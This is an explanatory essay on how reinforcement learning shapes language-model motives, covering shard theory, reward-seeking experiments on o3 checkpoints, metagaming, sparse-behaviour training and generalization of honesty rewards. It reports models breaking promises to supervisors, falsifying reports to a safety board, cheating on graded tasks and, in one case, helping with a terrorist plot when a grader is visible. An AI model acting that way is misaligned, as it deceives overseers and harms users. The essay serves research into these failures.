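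These conditions are hard to meet. A model could choose nearly all its actions by guessing what the grader wants without contradicting either prediction, provided it never interfered with the grading. So Turner could be right about reward optimization even if reward-seeking, in the broader sense, became common.

### Networks that learn and plan for themselves

Turner's essay is about model-free policy gradients. PPO and GRPO are model-free because they adjust a policy directly, without building a model of the environment and searching it for the best plan. The writer and researcher Gwern objected that using a model-free algorithm offers less protection against reward seeking than it seems to, because the algorithm can train a network that itself learns or plans for reward. The algorithm strengthens whatever scores well, and on a hard enough range of tasks, working out what earns reward and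 planning to get it may score best.

Such networks exist. In experiments from 2016, researchers used model-free algorithms to train networks that received their previous reward as an input. The networks learned a procedure for finding reward, and could then work out which of several slot machines paid best with no further changes to their weights.

Turner gives a partial reply in a footnote to the essay, suggesting that the important factor is how much of an agent's computation comes from search while it is running. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a perfect planner for reward, would maximise its reward signal, but doubts that a system which searches ahead using a learned evaluation of positions would do the same. Planning also requires a goal, and a network could become very good at planning routes to trash without ever treating the button as a destination. Showing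 that a network plans therefore doesn't establish whether it seeks reward.

Gwern's objection has become more relevant since 2022. A model that writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning can consider several approaches, and guess how its answer will be checked, before it commits to one. Unlike the networks in the slot-machine experiments, it normally doesn't see its score. It has to infer from the task what the grader rewards, and its pretraining helps it do so.

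### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when such reasoning should spread. It divides rollouts into those that reason about the grader and act on that reasoning, and those that don't. If a share $p$ of rollouts are reward-seeking, the expected reward in one training environment is

$$\bar R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where $s$ is the average reward of reward-seeking rollouts and $\ell$ is the average reward of the others. The post calls $s$ the reward-seeking skill and $\ell$ the local skill, because the habits behind $\ell$ may work only in that environment. The difference $s - \ell$ is the skill gap. Reward-seeking spreads while the gap is positive, much as a trait does under the replicator equation.

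The skills also improve, each in proportion to how many rollouts use it, at a rate the post calls its learnability, and either can eventually become perfect. Suppose 1% of rollouts reason about the grader and 80% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. Reward-seeking starts to grow, but at first 99% of rollouts practice the local skill. If the local skill reaches an 80% success rate while reward-seeking is still rare, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading.

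Variety in the training tasks matters because of transfer. Let every environment pass on a fraction $c$ of each update to every other environment. With $N$ similar environments, learning in each one is then faster by a factor of

$$1 + (N-1)\,c$$

Asking what the grader checks may be useful in mathematics, programming and office tasks. With $c = 0.5$ and 100 environments, reward-seeking grows about 50 times as fast as it would in one environment. A trick for factorising polynomials doesn't help with office tasks, so with $c = 0$ this local skill improves at the same speed as in one environment. Training on many environments therefore makes reward-seeking much more likely to take over before the local skills catch up.

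The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Critical diversity is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. A rough calculation suggests why. A policy gradient raises the log-odds of a rare behaviour in proportion to how often the model samples it, so a behaviour that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as long to take over. The local skills still catch up on the same schedule, so reward-seeking needs about ten times as many environments to win.

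Simulations with up to 10,000 different environments showed the same pattern. They assumed that reward-seeking helps on average and that it transfers at least as well as the direct skills, which are the assumptions most open to doubt. One reader argued that reward-seeking may depend on local skill, because knowing that the grader rewards a correct proof isn't enough to produce one. If so, training might do better to strengthen only the local skill. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and is not reward-seeking. So even if varied training favours general strategies, it could favour careful checking or good arithmetic. Another reader thought that task-specific motives could make a task's best strategies easier to notice.

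Turner noticed the same possibility in 2022. If an agent's tasks range from solving mazes to writing sonnets, all of them might strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens its own heuristics only in a narrow context. Turner added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks. In the toy model, this reply fails when thinking about reward brings a higher score than the task-specific heuristics do and learning to think about reward on one task carries over to others.

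Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar argument about any motive that applies in every context, including scheming, where a model scores well only to protect some long-term goal of its own. But a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning to connect its goal to its score. If training never uses the part of that reasoning that determines when to stop cooperating, that part might weaken until the model just seeks high scores.

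*Physics of RL* called for experiments on small language models in which researchers could measure, or even set, the skill gap, learnability and transfer. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research have since tested their own framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Holding computation fixed matters because adding environments to the toy model also adds training. The framework makes the hypothesis much more precise, but researchers still have to measure whether reward-seeking scores and transfers better in a given training run.

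### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a direct test for this motive. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model's behavior doesn't show which of the two it is following. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that the grader rewards one thing and the developer wants another.

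They first chose matters of style in the Python programming language that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated it as fact. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

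$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

where $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the model follows the grader completely, the gap is 1. If it follows users completely, the gap is −1. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models respond, so the model can't get the behaviour by copying an example.

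The experiment needs the opposing preference because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In a pilot, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and told it only that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, so it wrote comprehensions. Without an opposing preference, a helpful model might likewise follow the grader because it assumes that users want whatever the grader rewards.

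Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law. If later checkpoints had simply become better at acting on any belief from the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

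They also tested a moral choice. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

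In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader. When the late checkpoint believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any of the documents. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept the promise nearly every time, even though it also believed its developers wanted the task finished. Whether it behaved honestly depended on what it thought would score well.

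To check whether the method would find reward-seeking in any model, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please. The researchers also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the habit less deeply.

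The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents may have favoured one party in a way nobody noticed, and in some environments the models seldom recalled the new beliefs. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants a good score for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Schoen, one of the researchers, has pointed out that the tested models were almost certainly not trained in groups, whereas newer models presumably are. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, some did not behave as if each simply wanted the most reward for its own episode.

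The finding also does not overturn Turner's first prediction. The promise-breaking rate of 87% is above the 70% threshold, but the model was finishing its task and did not interfere with the grading. A transcript from a late checkpoint comes closer to contradicting the prediction. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4. Here the model sought reward instead of doing the task, but the researchers picked the example for illustration, and the model still did not interfere with the grader.

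The effect may also be specific to some training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, so it may have missed a small change, but it is a reason not to assume that the o3 trend applies to training in general.

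### Reasoning about graders and oversight

Models can also reason about grading without acting to get the grader's approval. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fill in a company's safety log might reason about whether a language model will score the entry for believability.

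Metagaming became more common during the same o3 training run, on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no alignment environments. In the safety-log task, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend.

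As the model reasoned more about oversight, its behavior did not get consistently better or worse. In one test, it privately answered a survey about its desire for power and then had to send a copy of its answers to a safety board. Over the run, it considered more theories of what the test rewarded, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start. Reasoning about graders is therefore a poor measure of reward-seeking, because a model seeks reward only if its beliefs about what is rewarded change what it does.

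Later safety training had mixed effects. In the safety-log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the late checkpoint and the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the large drop in metagaming meant that the model had better reasons for behaving well or that it had stopped writing down its old reasons.

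Olmo 3 is further evidence that a model can become more inclined to mention evaluation without becoming more inclined to serve the evaluator. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that the model mentioned being evaluated at a rate of only about 1% during pretraining. The rate rose when the model learned to copy example responses, collapsed when it trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and rose again with reinforcement learning. Yet reinforcement learning did not make Olmo 3 side with its grader in vigji's test.

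Reward-seeking can depend closely on context, as an Anthropic study shows. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst training environments they could find, many of them easy to cheat. The model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated on many kinds of graded tasks. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, as the standard model would, but it would help if it was told in the prompt that its response would be graded and it could clearly see the grader.

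This is close to what shard theory would predict from such training. Cheating earned reward when signs of grading were present, so the disposition to cheat should be strongest where those signs appear. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given range of situations, so a model with a shard that steers towards the grader's approval whenever a grader seems to be present would be reward-seeking in those situations.

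### The algorithm and the starting point

These arguments apply to both GRPO and PPO. The toy model has neither a critic nor a group of rollouts, and assumes only that training makes better-scoring reasoning more common. Apart from errors in PPO's critic, both algorithms on average make a written thought about the grader more common when it leads to a better score.

PPO could differ from GRPO when the critic is a second output on the policy's own network, as some developers build it, instead of a separate network. Training the critic to predict reward then changes layers that the policy also uses, which might give the policy better internal estimates of how it is scoring. The experiments so far can't show whether this makes reward-seeking more likely. Olmo 3's developers used a version of GRPO, but OpenAI has not published the algorithm behind o3, and the two models differ in many other ways.

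The o3 results are strong evidence against the picture of a learner that forms its other motives before it discovers reward, but much weaker evidence against the idea that reward strengthens what the learner was already doing. Language models begin reinforcement learning with ideas about graders, and training makes them act more on the ideas that help them score well. Turner reached the same conclusion about the mechanism when conceding the point about pretraining. However, shard theory's account of reinforcement no longer supports any general forecast about reward-seeking, because it predicts a robot that cares about trash and a language model that cares about its grader, depending on what each was thinking when the rewards began.

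An experiment on a model that had never read about AI, graders or exams would test the mechanism more strongly. If that model came to seek reward as readily as an ordinary model, reward-seeking would depend little on ideas the model already had, and Turner's second prediction might also fail. That result still would not refute the version of the claim that Turner adopted in November 2022, which allows rewards to build new circuits as well as strengthen old ones.

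## How the starting model and the range of training tasks limit what is reinforced

The late o3 checkpoint could serve its grader because it had already learned about graders in pretraining. Shard theory predicts more generally that rewards act on what a learner already does, so early reinforcement limits what later rewards can strengthen. It also predicts that a value stays tied to the contexts in which it earned reward, as the routine for taking out a wallet stays tied to cash registers. Experiments with language models support the first prediction fairly well but the second less well, because rewards in one kind of conversation can change behaviour in quite different ones.

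### Behaviours too rare to sample

PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, which means they train on responses that the current policy or a recent version of it wrote. A response the model never writes gets no signal, however well it would have scored. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because a developer can train the model to copy any text.

Suppose each update uses 128 rollouts. A behaviour found in 1 response in 100 appears about 1.3 times per update, while one found in 1 response in a million appears about once every 7,800 updates. The difference looks far smaller in log-odds, the scale on which the replicator equation describes growth. On that scale, the more common behaviour starts 4.6 below even odds and the rarer one 13.8 below. At the growth rate used earlier, 0.05 per update, the more common behaviour needs about 92 updates to reach even odds and the rarer one about 276.

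The rarer behaviour therefore needs only three times as many updates according to the equation, but the model samples it 10,000 times less often. In 276 updates the model writes about 35,000 responses, and there is only a 3.5% chance that any of them contains the behaviour. The equation describes the average over many possible runs, and in nearly all of those runs the model would not have sampled the behaviour by then, so training could not have reinforced it.

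Reflection AI, the company that built Beam, uses a version of the equation that includes the cost of sampling. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a behaviour's total push depends on how many rollouts contain it, so its log-odds $L$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of rollouts with the behaviour, $g$ is its reward advantage in standard deviations within a group, and $\kappa\eta$ is the learning constant. With $g$ held fixed, a behaviour that starts at 1 in a million takes about 9,000 times as long to reach even odds as one that starts at 1 in 100.

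Reflection measured $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups before training. The same reasoning, applied to the reward, implies that reward should rise in proportion to the spread of scores within a group. This prediction had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains across 318 GRPO runs. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses succeeds, indicates how much the model could gain by always giving its best answer. It predicted the gains less well, with a correlation of 0.46, because a model with room to improve still learns little if most groups have identical rewards and so provide no training signal.

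The equation for behaviours also correctly predicted whether misbehaviours would increase or decrease under different reward functions. Reflection used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes to reduce formulaic answers and needless formatting. These forecasts are a modest version of what Udell wanted from shard theory, although they can be made without the concept of a shard.

Reflection also wanted Beam to admit when it didn't know an answer, which the model rarely did. Reflection first fine-tuned it on supervised examples, about two-thirds of them abstentions and one-third correct answers. This gave GRPO more abstentions to reinforce. GRPO then taught the model when to abstain by rewarding a correct answer with 1, an abstention with 0.5 and a wrong answer with 0. Before GRPO, the model gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained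 at low effort. After GRPO, it did so on 12%.

### The key and the hammer

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a small world where they could set how rare the right action was. They trained language models, most with about 10 million parameters, from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but on 1 chest in 20 the lock has changed and only the hammer will open it. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice.

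The researchers varied how often the games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point, then trained the models with GRPO to leave the room. When the games showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. Training instead cut the switch's already low probability by between a quarter and a half. The key usually works, so it kept earning reward. This directly demonstrates the first prediction, because rewards for an old habit crowded out a better one that the model had hardly tried.

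Whether a run learned the switch depended on the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won, which the researchers could estimate before training. A run had a 1 in 10 chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups, an even chance with 35, and a 9 in 10 chance with 80. The total number of attempts predicted learning less well. Runs with groups of 256 made as many attempts in total as runs with groups of 4, but their successes were concentrated in fewer groups, and only 1 of 10 runs learned the switch.

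Whether a behavior is too rare to learn therefore depends on the length of training. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. The early rewards for the key had also done little lasting harm. Of 30 runs that had failed to learn the switch, 21 learned it when training continued, compared with 9 of 10 runs that began from the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. One long run succeeded for 9 of 10 random seeds, whereas at least one of eight fresh starts sharing the same budget succeeded for only 3 of 10, so the long runs had evidently been making progress before it was visible.

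Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues didn't test PPO. PPO has no groups, so the number of successful attempts might matter more than it does in GRPO, but PPO still can't reinforce a switch that the model never makes.

### When two strategies earn the same reward

A behaviour that is common enough to sample may still lose to an equally good one that started out more common. Geodesic shows this in a toy model with three actions, where the average push on an action is its probability times its advantage, as in the policy with separate logits that Soubki and colleagues trained. Suppose the model chooses A 20% of the time and B 10%, both with a reward of 1, and otherwise chooses C, with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.3, so A gets a push of $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$ and B gets 0.07. A therefore becomes even more common relative to B, although both earn the same reward. Under the simple replicator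 equation, both would grow by the same factor and A would stay twice as common as B.

In Geodesic's model, this lead keeps growing as long as some worse action still has probability to lose. If A and B start with equal probability, which one gets ahead depends on chance in the first few samples, especially with small batches and large steps. The simulations use RLOO, and Geodesic expects GRPO to behave similarly.

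A and B could also be motives, such as helping the user and scoring well. Suppose both motives complete every training task equally often. Whichever is more common at the start takes over, so the reward alone doesn't determine which motive grows, as with the diner in the pizza story. The training curves look the same either way, and the difference appears only in situations where the motives lead to different actions.

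The effect is weaker when one strategy scores better. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while cheating always works. If cheating starts out rare, the model first learns to solve tasks honestly. With enough further training, though, it switches to cheating, so the good start only delays the better-rewarded strategy.

Real training runs can also differ in ways that don't show up in their training rewards. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applied GRPO to early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. From a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, accuracy on school-level word problems rose from about 2% to 18% with the best random seed but barely rose with others. The training rewards of a good and a bad run were nearly identical. After about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the outcome depended less heavily on the seed. The runs differed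 in skill, so the experiment supports only part of Geodesic's account.

A starting disposition doesn't always survive training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI between pretraining and later training. This made the model less aligned in settings close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AI. A disposition can grow in a rich-get-richer way only if it influences rewarded rollouts. If it seldom comes up while the model solves reasoning problems, it gets little reinforcement, and changes to the shared weights may weaken it.

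### New abilities or more reliable ones

If training can reinforce only what the model samples, it may never add abilities. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct, for a large $k$. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 100% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 31% to 50%, while average pass@100 falls from about 93% to 50%. Researchers call it sharpening when pass@1 rises but pass@k does not.

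The case for sharpening goes back to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* reports that the paper's trained models were right more often, but that the untrained models solved more problems at least once when given about 1,000 tries at each. The post also describes an experiment in which random rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models but not those of other model families. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the gain was already in the Qwen models.

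One commenter on the post cited ProRL, a study in which much longer training did extend what a model could solve. The commenter suspected that the conflicting results came from too little training, or from methods that let the model's responses become too similar for it to keep exploring. Another commenter expected training to make the easiest changes first. It would make existing methods more reliable, then connect old circuits in new ways, and build new behaviour only when nothing easier worked.

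*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) breaks down the gain in more detail for physics and competition mathematics. Part of the gain came from finishing, because the trained models more often reached an answer before running out of tokens. When the original model had enough tokens, the gain came from reliability. Reach contributed least. Yang measures it as the number of problems that a trained model solves and its original got wrong in all eight tries, minus the number where the reverse happened. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved. In a random sample, nine of ten new steps that a human confirmed also appeared in the original model's responses.

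That last result is good evidence for the premise that new behaviour develops mostly from computations the learner already has. A solution can be new as a whole even if nearly every step in it is familiar. It would count as a new ability if we measured only the number of problems solved, though researchers studying the model's internal computations might find few new ones.

The starting model also affects whether GRPO raises pass@32 along with pass@1. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, GRPO after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while GRPO applied directly to the pretraining checkpoint raised both. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions had already taught the model most of the available approaches. On harder competition problems, direct GRPO improved all the measures by 5 to 10 points, but they remained lower than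 for models trained on worked solutions.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 hard problems that it initially solved about 2% of the time. Ordinary GRPO lowered pass@k below its starting value because the model's few successes were concentrated on a few problems, and training kept reinforcing those successes. When the researchers used hints to produce a wider range of correct responses, the model learned to solve problems it previously could not solve without help. GRPO could evidently reinforce the new solutions once the hints had produced them.

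Much larger models have gained a great deal from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a comparison that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published on 4 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The later o3 scored 149 with only a slightly lower loss. Kaplan argues that large-scale reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss. These figures count against the idea that sharpening is a minor effect, but they don't show how much of the gain was new ability, because a model can also score higher by becoming more reliable.

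Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens old habits or also teaches new skills depends on the training conditions. In the key-and-hammer experiments, the same algorithm sharpened old habits when successes were scarce, but taught a nearly absent skill when training lasted long enough to collect more successes. Most of the controlled evidence for sharpening comes from conditions in which useful new behaviour was rare, and developers can change those conditions with more training, hints or examples.

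### Rewards for honesty in health conversations

A value that stays tied to the context where it was learned should have little effect elsewhere. OpenAI ran the most direct test of this in 2026, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues). OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with invented conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The conversations covered 15 traits in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the standard data alone.

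The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real user data, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

Another model, whose added conversations were all about health, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In one of these evaluations, the model faces a coding task it can't complete honestly. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, so rewards for good conduct in medical conversations had made it less likely to cheat at programming. A model whose added conversations left out health and science also improved on health evaluations.

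Training on the conversations wasn't enough to produce these effects. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. The model rewarded for the traits refused more requests, including 2.7% of everyday ones, up from 1.5%. But it still scored better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only responses in which neither model refused. In the main text, Jagadeesh and colleagues call the method only "RL", so the result can't be credited specifically to GRPO or PPO.

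They suggest that the spread occurs because pretraining teaches a model many characters, or personas, and later training selects one and adjusts its traits. A reward for honesty about medicine would then make the assistant more honest in general. Shard theory's pizza and trash examples suggest that reinforcement has a much more local effect, producing a set of routines that respond to particular cues.

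*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that this kind of spread can also be harmful. The researchers started with a model that could respond as either of two policies, called Alice and Bob, and gave it two versions of the same questions. Reinforcement on Bob's version raised accuracy there, but accuracy on Alice's version fell to 0%. The model still had the knowledge, but it had learned to respond as Bob even where Bob failed. The improvement in accuracy was limited to Bob's version, as shard theory would predict, but the tendency to respond as Bob spread well beyond the context in which it was reinforced.

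### Training that changes only narrow behaviour

However, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey cites no PPO or GRPO experiment for this, and alignment training also includes supervised methods. The remark is still useful as a practitioner's judgement across many attempts, whereas a published study usually reports one attempt that worked.

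In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, training a model on scenarios like those in a blackmail test reduced blackmail on that test but not misbehaviour on separate audits, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*. Training that explained the reasons for good behaviour carried over better. The experiments used supervised training and synthetic documents, so they show that learned behaviour can be narrow, but not that reward makes it narrow. Hacker Opus would help with a terrorist plot only when it could see a grader, which is closer to the narrowness that shard theory predicts from reward.

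The hammer experiments suggest one reason results differ so much. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of the nine kinds of obstacle. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs, and for some but not all in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. At every obstacle, the usual tool failed and another was available, and training seems to have strengthened a general response to that pattern. Training on a test's particular scenarios may instead strengthen a response to features that only those scenarios share.

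Some of the GRPO training tasks for Beam, a much larger model, required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, Beam began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection reduced the problem by penalising needless follow-up questions and clarifications in Beam's helpfulness training. The original rewards had taught Beam to ask questions, but it needed different rewards in other training to learn when not to ask them.

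Shard theory defines context as the learner's internal state. A conversation about a doubtful medical study and a coding task with impossible tests have different subjects, but both may activate a computation about whether to admit a failure. If they do, a fair reading of the theory is that reinforcing the computation in one should affect the other, and the layer formula supports this reading.

But the reply can explain any result after the fact, because one can always suppose that the internal states were similar where a behaviour spread and different where it didn't. A researcher could test it by measuring, before training, how much the gradients from health conversations overlap with those from each evaluation, then checking whether the evaluations with the most overlap improve the most. If overlap predicted the gains better than similarity of subject did, that would be evidence for context-bound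 values in shard theory's sense.
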